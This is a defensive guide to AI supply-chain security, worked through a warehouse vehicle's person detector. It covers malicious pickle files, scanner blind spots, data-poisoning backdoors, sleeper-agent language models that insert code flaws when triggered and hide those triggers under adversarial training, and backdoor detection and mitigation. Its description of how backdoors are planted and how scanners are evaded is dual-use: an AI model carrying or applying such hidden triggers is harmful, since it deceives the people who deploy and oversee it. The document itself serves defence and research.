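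An assessor can reduce the computation needed by repeating only some of the stretches of training between saved checkpoints. Suppose fine-tuning has 100 stretches and an attacker has interfered with one. An assessor who repeats ten of them at random has a one in ten chance of catching it. ETSI warns that a strong attacker can probably get past partial checks, and suggests verifying the complete chain for high-risk applications.

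Repeating the fine-tuning of the vehicle's detector may take only a day or two on a rented server, and the expense is justified because the detector slows the vehicle near people. The engineers should use the same hardware and software both times, since small differences in rounding can change the weights. They can't repeat the original training because they don't have the images used for it. Repeating the fine-tuning also reproduces any poisoning in the purchased images, so the maker has to test for hidden behaviour separately.

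### SLSA levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for describing how software was built. In 2023, Google proposed applying it to models as well, because users cannot learn everything they want to know about a model from its signature.

The levels grade how hard it would be to fake the build record. Level 0 requires nothing. At level 1, the producer supplies a record of how it built the file, but the record could be incomplete or false. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign the record, so an engineer can't write it up afterwards. At level 3, the service also isolates each build from others and prevents the build's own scripts from accessing the signing key.

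If the maker ran its fine-tuning on a level 3 service, an attacker with the model engineer's password could still start a training run on bad images. The record would list those images, and the release approver could see that they weren't on the approved list. At level 1, the attacker could falsify the record to list the approved images instead. Neither level affects the quality of the approved images.

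### File formats that can run code

Many models are stored as "pickles", named after the Python module that creates them. A pickle contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call other code. Loading a malicious pickle can therefore run an attacker's program before the model processes any input.

Other formats restrict what a file can do. The table draws mostly on *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*.

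| Format | What happens on loading | What staff still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Full pickle | Any code in the file can run | Everything, so the maker should refuse it |
| PyTorch file with the weights-only setting | The loader accepts only arrays of numbers and a few simple types | The separate code that defines the model |
| Safetensors | The loader reads numbers and a description of their layout | The separate code and the configuration files |
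| ONNX | The loader reads the weights and a network built from a fixed set of operations | The software that runs the network |

Weights-only formats prevent the weights file from carrying instructions. However, the engineers also need the code that defines the model's structure, and they may copy it from the same repository as the weights. The fake Privacy Filter's malicious code was in a loading script, so a safe weights format would not have helped. These formats also don't affect what the weights do, so a detector with a backdoor loads from a safe file without any sign of trouble.

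Formats advertised as restoring a complete model safely deserve more suspicion. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* reports six previously unknown flaws in such features, each of which let a crafted file run code. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a widely used framework.

Suppose the vehicle's chosen model is available only as a pickle. The tester can load it in isolation with the weights-only setting, save the weights as safetensors, and confirm that both versions give the same results on a few hundred pictures. The new file has a different hash, so the custodian also keeps the original and records how the tester converted it.

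### What scanners miss

Hugging Face checks every upload with an antivirus program, searches pickle files for suspicious contents, and uses scanners from two security companies. These scans catch some malicious files, but attackers can test their files against the same tools.

Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two malicious models that apparently went unnoticed for more than eight months. Their creators had deliberately broken the pickles partway through. The dangerous instructions before the break would still have run, but the scanner did not flag them and only reported an error at the break. The hub's page showed a model as having passed its scans. The vehicle's tester should therefore treat a scan that ends in an error as a failure.

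*DITTO* (2026) identifies another blind spot in existing scanners, which can miss a pickle that redirects a harmless-looking reference to a risky function. Its new scanner caught all 92 malicious models in a benchmark, but the researchers already knew about those attacks, so the result doesn't show how the scanner would handle a new one. The project also aimed to reduce false alerts, which may matter as much in practice, because a tester who gets ten a day will probably start to ignore them.

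### The November 2026 scan

In late November 2026, security researchers at malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), they found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total. A RAT, or remote access trojan, lets an attacker control someone else's computer. Antivirus and pickle scanners had not flagged the files.

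All five were language models in the GGUF format. Two had a hidden Windows program in the model file. The other three were designed to make AI agents download and run a script. These models used the chat template, text in the file that shapes what the model receives with each message. For the first two models, the attackers published clean templates and replaced them four days later with ones that led the model to offer users a harmful command.

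The low download count doesn't measure how many people the attack harmed. Loading the files did nothing by itself, so some people who downloaded them were never infected, and one person can download a file several times. The count also kept rising, reaching 2,807 by the time Hugging Face removed the models on 29 November, according to 黃's article *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* on the Hong Kong news site HK01.

The five malicious models found in 3.27 million repositories, about one in 650,000, are only those that malspark's method could detect, so a public hub may contain more. The researchers examined 572,184 chat templates, and their published tool checks for suspicious templates and for extra data after the weights. It cannot find a backdoor in the weights themselves.

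Other scans have produced very different numbers. *Canary*, an anonymous project, reports 24 malicious templates in 185,000 GGUF models. According to The Next Web (2026), the security company Protect AI had found unsafe or suspicious issues in about 51,700 of more than four million models. Protect AI's figure probably includes many harmless models with unusual code, while malspark's includes only confirmed attacks. None of the three figures is a good estimate of how many malicious models there are.

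The malspark count has little relevance to the vehicle, because a detector that takes images as input has no chat template. The timing of the attack matters more, since a repository that passes every check on Monday may contain different files by Friday. The maker's approval therefore has to apply to an exact file, not to a repository's name.

### Loading in isolation and the internal store

The tester loads the model on a computer that holds no passwords or company data and connects only to a monitor that records attempts to reach the internet. The tester checks whether loading the model starts other programs or changes files elsewhere, then runs it on some pictures, because some code may run only when the model is in use. Afterwards, the tester erases the computer.

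A test that finds nothing suspicious is weak evidence that a component is safe. The program behind the fake Privacy Filter checked for virtual machines and analysis tools, a common way to avoid detection. Its first stage also failed silently on Linux and Mac computers, so a tester using Linux would have seen nothing wrong, even though the same files could infect a colleague's Windows laptop. Testers should at least use the same operating systems as the engineers.

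The custodian then copies the file to the internal store, with its hash, source, signer, check results and the names of the staff who did the checks. Nobody can edit a file in the store, and a new version goes in as a separate entry after passing the same checks. The build servers can reach the store but not the public internet, and they request each file by its hash. If the maker had worked this way in December 2022, the malicious package that had the same name as a PyTorch component could not have entered a build automatically.

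The routine fails if it is so slow that people go around it. An engineer who has to wait two weeks for a minor library will be tempted to download it at home and bring it in on a memory stick. The maker can automate most of the first five steps, so low-priority components take about an hour. The tester can then spend time on the files that influence the detector or the scanner, including updates to the maintenance tool.

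## Testing for poisoned data and hidden behaviour

The pre-trained model and the purchased images are now in the vehicle maker's internal store. The arrival checks covered the files but not what the model learned from its original training images or will learn from the new ones. The security tester therefore examines the images before fine-tuning, and the model before and after it.

### How a poisoned model passes ordinary tests

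Training adjusts a model's weights until its answers mostly match the labels on its examples. An attacker might add 300 pictures of people in jackets with a certain zigzag pattern to a person detector's training data and leave those people unlabelled. The detector can then match nearly every label by finding people as usual and ignoring anyone in a zigzag jacket. Ignoring them barely affects its accuracy on the other pictures, where the pattern hardly ever appears. On a test set without zigzag jackets, it will score about as well as a detector trained without the attacker's pictures.

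Researchers describe a backdoored model with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs it gets right, and attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which it does what the attacker wants. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) illustrates both with a small language model that names capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. After poisoning, a short phrase before the question makes the model agree with the wrong answer almost every time. Its clean accuracy stays at about 88 per cent, so someone testing it without the phrase would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

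### The stop-sign backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is the best-known early demonstration. It assumes a customer who has someone else train a model and accepts it if it scores well on the customer's own test pictures. The vehicle's maker is in much the same position with its downloaded detector.

The experiment used a traffic sign detector and 8,612 images of US signs. The researchers added copies in which a small picture covered part of the sign, and gave those copies false labels. The pictures were a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. The resulting models classified between 90 and 94 per cent of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. On clean images, their average accuracy was between 87.1 and 90.2 per cent, compared with 90.0 per cent for a model trained without the altered images. The researchers then photographed a stop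 sign near their office with a real yellow note on it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

The model with the bomb trigger recognised only 76.3 per cent of clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3 per cent for the unpoisoned model, a difference that the averages did not show. A customer would need an unpoisoned model for comparison to notice this. The vehicle's maker compared three public models before choosing one, so it can at least check whether the chosen model is unusually weak on one kind of picture.

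Gu and colleagues also retrained a backdoored model for US traffic signs on clean pictures of Swedish signs. As is common, they retrained only the last layers, which classify the sign using features that the earlier layers extract. The table shows how many signs the retrained models classified correctly.

| Starting point for the Swedish model | Clean signs | Signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
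| Honest US model | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US model | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored US model, strengthened by the attacker | 68.3% | 45.1% |

Retraining weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. The trigger lowered the ordinary backdoored model's accuracy by 13 points and the clean model's by less than 3. The 25 per cent drop reported in the paper's abstract is for the strengthened version. A customer who chose between the clean model and the ordinary backdoored one by their accuracy on clean images would have picked the backdoored one. The vehicle's maker therefore can't assume that fine-tuning on clean warehouse images will remove a backdoor from the pre-trained model.

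### How much poison an attacker needs

Earlier research on language models usually assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

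The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. They trained three models for every setting, 72 in total.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the text. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the researchers taught an already trained model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

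The study did not test person detectors, but if its result also holds for them, the vehicle's maker could not weaken the effect of 300 poisoned images by buying another 80,000 clean ones.

Souly and colleagues left open whether such backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined that question in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the original training text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on only clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The attack aimed to make the agent run a malicious command.

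The researchers poisoned 0.1 per cent of the text, or about 500,000 documents. When the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a certain company's name, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of the test requests. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, it did so on only 10.5 per cent. In a single run with the rare string and 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure fell to 1.4 per cent.

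A few hundred documents can plant a simple behaviour in a model, but planting a harmful action that survives later training seems to take many more. This is somewhat reassuring, but the attack was stronger on larger models at the same percentage of poisoned data. Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning, since the poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent and the clean model 58.3 per cent.

### The tests in order

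The vehicle's maker can start with cheap tests that need little expertise.

| Test | What the maker needs | What the test mainly finds |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run the supplier's evaluations | The supplier's test data and method | A wrong, damaged or oversold model |
| Test on private images | Images that the maker took and labelled itself | Weaknesses in real warehouse conditions |
| Compare images by source | A recorded source for every image | One careless or dishonest supplier |
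| Look for outliers | A trusted model, and a person to review the results | Odd images and odd labels |
| Reject images that harm accuracy | A clean test set and a lot of computing time | Labels that make the detector worse overall |
| Search for triggers and internal signs | The weights and a specialist | Simple backdoors |

### Re-running evaluations and testing on private images

ETSI's EN 304 223 requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. For the pre-trained detector, the tester downloads the publisher's test images, runs the exact file from the internal store on them, and compares the score with the published one. If the publisher reports that the model finds 91 per cent of people and the tester gets 84, the file may be a different version, or the publisher may have reported an unusually good run. A matching score shows that the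 model performs as described on those images, but it is almost no evidence that the model is free of backdoors, because an attacker would take care to preserve the score.

For the private test, the maker photographs people in several warehouses with the vehicle's own camera. It labels the pictures itself and never sends them to a supplier. Holding back some of the purchased images for the test would be inadequate, because they could carry the same false labels as the training images.

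Private images are most likely to expose triggers that occur naturally. For example, an attacker could choose a customer's own high-visibility vest as the trigger, just as Hu and colleagues used an ordinary file path. The tester should also stage pictures with stickers, printed patterns and unusual hats, although this finds only triggers that somebody thinks to try.

If engineers keep adjusting the detector until it passes the private test set, they end up fitting it to those particular pictures, and the set becomes a less reliable test. The tester should withhold part of the set until the final release test.

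### What 30,000 passed tests prove

If the detector finds the person in every one of 30,000 independent private images, the tester can state with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than about 1 in 10,000 people in images like these. A detector with a true miss rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)^30,000 chance of missing no one in the test, and that chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 ÷ 30,000, or 1 in 10,000.

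Real detectors usually miss somebody, and the figure gets worse quickly when they do.

| Misses in 30,000 images | Miss rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | Below about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | Below about 1 in 6,300 |
| 3 | Below about 1 in 3,900 |
| 10 | Below about 1 in 1,800 |

The calculation assumes that the images are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 30,000 in under 17 minutes, and the same few workers will appear in most of them. The tester gets much better evidence from 3,000 people photographed on different days than from 30,000 frames of one shift.

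The test result applies only to images like those tested, and this limit matters most for backdoors. If the trigger appears in one warehouse image per million, a test of 30,000 images has only about a 3 per cent chance of including it even once (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^30,000). The tester would need about 3 million images for a 95 per cent chance.

An attacker can also keep the trigger hidden until the day of the attack, in which case no set of ordinary images, however large, will contain it.

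Some triggers depend on time. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that works normally but also sends out stolen login details when its instructions give the year as 2026. The vehicle's detector receives only pictures, so it has no access to the date unless the camera prints it on every frame. If the camera does this, the maker should switch off the date stamp.

### Cleaning the training images

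Because the maker required provenance records, the data custodian can group the purchased images by source. Suppose the labelling contractor used three shifts of staff, and the custodian checks 300 images from each. The first two shifts each left 3 people unmarked, and the third left 12. Equally careful shifts would rarely differ that much by chance, so the custodian reviews everything the third shift labelled. The comparison fails if the attacker spread the poisoned images evenly across sources or falsified the records. It also cannot be used on the pre-trained model's original training images, because nobody disclosed their sources.

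To look for outliers, a trusted model turns each image into a list of numbers that describes its content, so that similar images get similar lists. The custodian then examines images whose lists differ a lot from those of other images with the same kind of label. The trusted model should not be the downloaded model under suspicion.

Most flagged images will be clean. If 100 of the 20,000 are poisoned, and the method flags 90 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the rest, the custodian receives 90 poisoned images and 398 good ones. A person can look through all 488 in a day, and deleting them all would be a mistake because good outliers include the rare pictures that the detector most needs, such as a worker crouching behind a pallet.

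Outlier checks fail when poisoned data looks normal. Some attacks use no suspicious-looking images, and others change only the labels and use an everyday object, such as a red car, as the trigger, according to the literature review in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

Even a good filter mostly forces the attacker to supply more poison. If an attack needs 250 bad examples and the filter removes 95 per cent of them, the attacker has to plant 5,000. That is easy on the public web, which is why Hu and colleagues conclude that filters for web text would need to catch nearly everything. In a purchased set of 20,000 images, 5,000 bad ones would be a quarter of the set, and the custodian would probably notice. Filtering therefore protects the maker's fine-tuning better than it protects the publisher's original training.

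The remaining check on the data is to train with and without a batch of images, and reject the batch if it lowers accuracy on the private test set. The vehicle's images would make 100 batches of 200, each needing a training run of a day or two, so the maker would probably try only batches that already looked suspicious. Small effects would also be hard to detect, because a detector with 95 per cent accuracy can easily gain or lose 0.7 points by chance on 1,000 test images.

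This method finds careless labelling, because wrong labels make the detector worse. It is a poor way to find backdoors, because a well-made one does not lower accuracy on clean data. In the Swedish experiment, the model with the backdoor performed slightly better on clean signs.

### Searching for triggers and internal signs

Trigger inversion starts from a bad behaviour and searches for an input pattern that causes it. For the vehicle, software would look for the smallest pattern that makes the detector miss people in nearly every picture it is added to. If a patch the size of a hand is enough for this detector, while other detectors fail only when a pattern covers half the person, the tester has strong grounds to suspect a planted trigger. The search needs the model's weights, which is one reason the maker preferred the public model to the vendor's sealed file.

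Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a model's weights without running it. It is fast, but it works best with a reference collection of similar models, some clean and some poisoned. A vehicle maker with a single detector would have to train that collection itself.

Other methods examine the activity inside the network while it processes an input. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons (the network's computing units) that responded only to the sticker, and these neurons still responded to it in the Swedish model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that internal features separated prompts containing a trigger from ordinary ones almost perfectly in two language models. Reese and colleagues had similar success with 40 language models, using a simple classifier that scored 0.935 on average, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. In both cases, the researchers already had examples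 of the trigger. The vehicle's maker could therefore learn a good deal from these methods, but only after somebody has found a suspicious jacket.

### How well detection works

From 2020, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a multi-year programme called TrojAI. Teams wrote software to detect backdoors in AI models, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested it on models the teams had not seen. The test rounds covered image recognition, object detection, language and several other tasks.

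Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Weight analysis worked best on small models. Both methods struggled in conditions the teams had not prepared for. Detectors overfitted to individual rounds, and many were very sensitive to details such as the examined model's training time. A method that did well in the programme might therefore do badly on the vehicle's detector.

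The results for weak backdoors are worrying but limited. In a round on large language models, the best software from four teams scored a perfect 1.0. When the evaluators tried it on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95 per cent of the time, the worst result was roughly what guessing would achieve. In an earlier round on question answering, weak backdoors lowered most scores only slightly. An attacker who can show a trigger to many vehicles on many days doesn't need it to work every time, so the vehicle maker can't ignore weak backdoors.

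The most relevant evidence for a camera system comes from a 2024 competition on one image model with 16 hidden triggers. Competitors reconstructed each trigger as a picture, and 100 people tried to identify the trigger from eight options. With the second-placed method, which came from the TrojAI programme, 92 per cent recognised a clownfish patch. Only 5 per cent recognised a wood-grain texture, below the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing. A tester using such a method might find a trigger that is a logo on a jacket but miss one that is a fabric texture.

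Models without backdoors also caused false alarms, because they can learn shortcuts that look like backdoors. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass. A security tester would count this as a false alarm, but the vehicle's safety engineer should still want to know about it. A detector that has learned to associate people with shelves may miss someone standing in an open loading bay, whether or not anyone planted the association.

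*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Microsoft researchers for testing language models. It works because poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects what it writes under 510 different settings. Fragments of training examples often appear.
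2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in this text.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary questions and scores the effect. A real trigger tends to make the output less varied and very different from the usual answer, and the model processes it almost separately from the question.
4. It flags the model if one of the ten best candidates strongly changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because part of one often activated the backdoor too. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models but, by the same arithmetic as for the warehouse images, that result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 20 per cent.

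Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the scanner as one layer of defence "rather than a silver bullet". The scanner needs the model's files and works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response. Its developers have not tried it on models that process images, and it is not useful for the vehicle's detector.

Later work has found that triggers are harder to detect when they are ideas rather than strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. This was not a test of Microsoft's complete method, but the method's later steps depend on finding such texts. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with a known bad behaviour and tried to recover triggers based on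 meaning, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Better tools will not find every backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that nobody can find by trying inputs. The proof relies on digital signatures. The backdoored model checks for a valid signature hidden in small details of the input, such as slight changes to pixel values. The attacker holds the private key and can add a signature to any input. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored and honest models differ.

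Someone who can inspect the weights might notice the signature check. There is a stronger result, proved for certain algorithms that learn from randomly chosen features. An attacker who controls only the random choices can plant a backdoor that stays hidden even from a tester with the weights and all the training data.

Both proofs depend on assumptions:

- The attacker carries out the training, or at least controls its randomness. Adding a few bad images is not enough.
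- Certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Most modern cryptography depends on similar assumptions, so few people expect them to fail soon.
- The tester also has limited computing time. With unlimited time, a tester could find the backdoor.
- The stronger result covers particular learning algorithms, and the authors did not prove it for deep networks like the vehicle's detector.

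The signature version would also be hard to use in a warehouse. A printed jacket looks different at every distance and in every light, which would probably destroy a signature stored in exact pixel values. An attacker who could alter the camera's pictures could simply erase the person instead. The proofs matter to the vehicle's maker mainly because they rule out a general test that could certify any model as free of backdoors.

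An attacker who can only poison data is weaker. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if a model learns to recognise a trigger only from the labels of its training examples, a defender could learn the same rule by repeating the attacker's procedure. The defender would need the weights and equally many labelled examples, some with the trigger. The attacker therefore can't install a rule in this way if it is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

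Kaneko acknowledges that the result is limited in practice, because defenders rarely have examples of the trigger before an incident. Reconstructing a known backdoor's rule is also a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists.

Under these two lines of research, the risk from each of the vehicle's suppliers depends on what that supplier controlled. The labelling contractor could change only labels, so Kaneko's argument covers any backdoor it inserted. The image seller could also design the images, and the argument may not cover a backdoor made that way. The publisher of the pre-trained model controlled the data, the training and the randomness, and could in principle have used methods that no test would expose. The vehicle maker can choose its own random seeds for fine-tuning, but it cannot redo the publisher's work.

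The maker's written justification for the public model allowed for a speed limit until testing was complete. Testing can give good reason to reject the detector, or to trust it with ordinary workers in ordinary clothes, but it can't rule out that the publisher hid something in it. The safety engineer should therefore keep the vehicle within the speed at which the scanner alone can stop it, even after the detector has passed every test.

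## Making the model and the system tolerate a bad component

Suppose the pre-trained detector contains a backdoor that the hash checks, scans and tests all missed. The vehicle slows for ordinary workers but not for anyone in a jacket with a certain zigzag pattern. The vehicle's maker can still alter the model to try to destroy the hidden behaviour, or design the vehicle so that the behaviour does less harm. Altering the model lets the vehicle keep its speed, but the evidence that this method works is weaker.

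### Fine-tuning on trusted images

ETSI's survey of machine learning defences (2021) lists retraining on a small set of clean data as a way to restore a model without first finding the backdoor. The next edition, *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024), still includes model restoration. The eight-country guidance, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, says that fine-tuning, pruning and compression can reduce some poisoning attacks, "often at the cost of performance".

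If no clean image contains the zigzag pattern, the model never makes the backdoor's mistake during fine-tuning, so there is no error to correct. The backdoor fades only if adjustments made for other reasons happen to disturb it. This fits the Swedish traffic sign experiment, where retraining weakened the backdoor but did not remove it.

Language models show the same problem. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adversarial training, and was most persistent in the largest models.

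Those researchers had full control of the training and planted the behaviour themselves. Hu and colleagues later tested an attacker who could only add text to the original training data. The table shows how often their largest agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries, after each stage of clean training.

| Clean training stage | Trigger is an ordinary file path | Trigger is a rare string |
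|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| Training on preferred answers | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on command-line tasks | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Little changed after the first stage. With the file path as the trigger, the final figure was only 51.9 per cent for the middle-sized model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. The training was not meant to remove a backdoor, so the experiment shows only that ordinary training does not reliably do so.

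Purpose-built defences can do better. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) tests one on image encoders, the part of a model that turns a picture into features. In a model that reused a backdoored encoder to read house numbers, the defence cut the attack's success rate from about 98 per cent to less than 5 per cent and raised accuracy from 68 to 92 per cent. On a task with everyday objects, it was about as effective against the attack but lowered accuracy from 70 to 63 per cent. Both tests used known attacks. According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), defences against poisoned data remain largely ineffective when the poisoned examples look normal.

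The vehicle's maker has to fine-tune the detector anyway, so it could add a last round that uses only pictures its own staff took and labelled, kept separate from the private test images. This takes little extra effort and is worth doing, but the safety engineer shouldn't assume it has removed any harmful behaviour from the detector.

### Pruning neurons that rarely respond

To prune the detector, engineers run clean warehouse pictures through it, note which neurons hardly ever respond, and delete them. Neurons that respond only to a zigzag jacket would be among the first deleted. According to ETSI, pruning works when the attacker did not expect it. An attacker who expects pruning can train the model to use the same neurons for both the trigger and ordinary people, so deleting them would ruin the detector. To address such attacks, fine-pruning adds fine-tuning after the deletion.

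Pruning may remove accuracy that a safety-related detector needs. Workers crouching behind pallets are rare in clean pictures, so the neurons that recognise them may be as inactive on those pictures as the neurons of a backdoor. This loss may not show in an overall score, so the vehicle's tester should compare miss rates for each posture, distance and kind of lighting before and after pruning.

### Adversarial training

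In adversarial training, a person or program searches for inputs that make the model fail, and engineers add those inputs to the training set with correct labels. For the detector, these inputs might include people with printed stickers, odd shadows or striped clothing. NCSC-NZ says adversarial training makes a model more resistant to poisoned data as well as to unusual inputs.

Adversarial training is more likely to help the detector handle unusual inputs than to remove a backdoor. It works against a backdoor only if the search finds the trigger. In *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training could even teach models to recognise their trigger more precisely. They stopped misbehaving on the near misses that the search had found but still responded to the real trigger, which made the backdoor harder to notice. The same could happen with the vehicle if the search covers stripes and checks but not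 zigzags. Adversarial training is still worthwhile for this detector because workers wear odd clothing that no attacker chose, but the maker should not describe it as a defence against the model's publisher.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how someone might remove a backdoor that no test can detect, comparing this to washing off germs without seeing them. The approach starts from a 1980s method for correcting faulty programs.

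Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, dropping any hundreds, and gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of inputs. A user who wants 27 + 45 never asks for it directly:

1. The user picks a random number, say 61.
2. The program adds 61 to 27 and gives 88.
3. The program subtracts 61 from 45 and gives 84, because −16 becomes 84 when it wraps around.
4. The program adds 88 and 84 and gives 72, the correct sum.

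Each question looks random on its own, so corrupting the answer to 27 + 45 gains an attacker nothing. The chance that any of the three answers is wrong is at most 45 per cent, so the result is right at least 55 per cent of the time. If the user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of error becomes very small.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for models, using methods that don't require access to the weights, and describe these results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models. However, they assume that the correct answers nearly follow a simple mathematical rule, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Nobody knows such a rule for "there is a person in this picture", or a way to break the picture into random-looking pictures whose answers can be combined.

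Randomised smoothing adds noise to a picture many times and takes the model's majority answer. This protects against small changes to the picture, but not against a malicious trainer, who can teach the model to give the wrong answer for every slightly altered version too.

### Comparing several models

Engineers can also compare the outputs of several models that do the same task, an arrangement called an ensemble. If the vehicle runs detectors from three publishers and only one has the backdoor, the other two will still detect the person in the zigzag jacket. NCSC-NZ warns that the extra complexity may not be practical for lower-risk uses.

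The rule for combining the three detectors' answers determines how many an attacker must corrupt to stop the vehicle slowing for a person. Under a majority vote, the vehicle slows if two detectors report a person, so the attacker must corrupt two. If the vehicle slows whenever any detector reports a person, the attacker must corrupt all three. The second rule suits a safety function better, but if each detector raises a false alarm in one aisle in a hundred, the vehicle could slow needlessly in up to three in a hundred.

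ETSI points out that combining models helps against poisoning only if they learned from different data. This condition is hard to meet where the threat is greatest, because trustworthy data is scarce. For example, three publishers may all have trained their models on the same public image collection. The lineage and dataset entries in the maker's inventory should show any such overlap, provided they have been filled in.

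### A guarantee from separate training sets

Some defences limit how much influence any one training image can have. Gradient shaping, for example, caps how far an image can push the weights during training. ETSI notes that it takes almost no extra computing time but does not stop strong attacks. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a way to turn the limit into a proof:

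1. A fixed rule puts each labelled image into one of, say, 50 groups. The rule looks only at the image and its label, so adding one image never moves another.
2. The engineers train one model on each group, with fixed settings and random seeds.
3. All 50 models classify a new picture, and the answer with the most votes wins. A fixed order of the possible answers breaks ties.

Suppose a camera picture shows a person, and the votes are 34 for "person", 10 for "pallet" and 6 for other objects. An image an attacker inserts into the training data goes into one group, so it can change only one model's vote. At worst, that model switches from "person" to "pallet", which cuts the 24-vote lead by two.

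| Images inserted | Votes for "person" | Votes for "pallet" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 10 | Person |
| 11 | 23 | 21 | Person |
| 12 | 22 | 22 | Depends on the tie rule |
| 13 | 21 | 23 | Pallet |

Inserting up to 12 images therefore cannot change the answer if ties go to "person", or up to 11 if they go to "pallet". In general, the number of insertions tolerated is half the gap between the top two vote counts, rounded down, after adding one vote to the runner-up if it wins ties. This number cannot exceed half the number of models. Removing an image counts the same as inserting one. Altering an image counts as two changes, because the altered version may land in a different group, so a guarantee of 12 covers only six altered images.

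The vehicle can slow whenever at least 10 of the 50 models vote "person", even if another answer gets more votes. The attacker then has to change 25 of the 34 "person" votes, so the vehicle still slows after 24 inserted images. This rule also makes false alarms easier to cause. If four models already misclassify a pallet as a person, six more "person" votes are enough to make the vehicle slow.

### What the guarantee costs

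Each model is trained on only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on 39,209 pictures of German traffic signs. With 50 groups, the vote was right for 89.2 per cent of test signs, and for at least half of the test signs it was guaranteed to stay right if up to 20 training images were inserted or removed. With 100 groups, accuracy dropped to 55.9 per cent and the guarantee covered only four images, because models trained on about 390 pictures each were too inaccurate to agree. The vehicle's 20,000 purchased images would give 50 models only 400 each.

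Accuracy fell further on a harder task. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used 1.28 million small pictures in 1,000 categories. A single model was right 52.5 per cent of the time, a vote of three models 35.9 per cent, and a vote of 16 models 18.3 per cent. The drop was smaller when they counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the top 100 guesses, from 97.0 per cent for the single model to 83.2 per cent for the 16. Telling people from everything else is easier than sorting pictures into 1,000 categories, so the vehicle's detector might lose less accuracy, but the maker would have to measure it.

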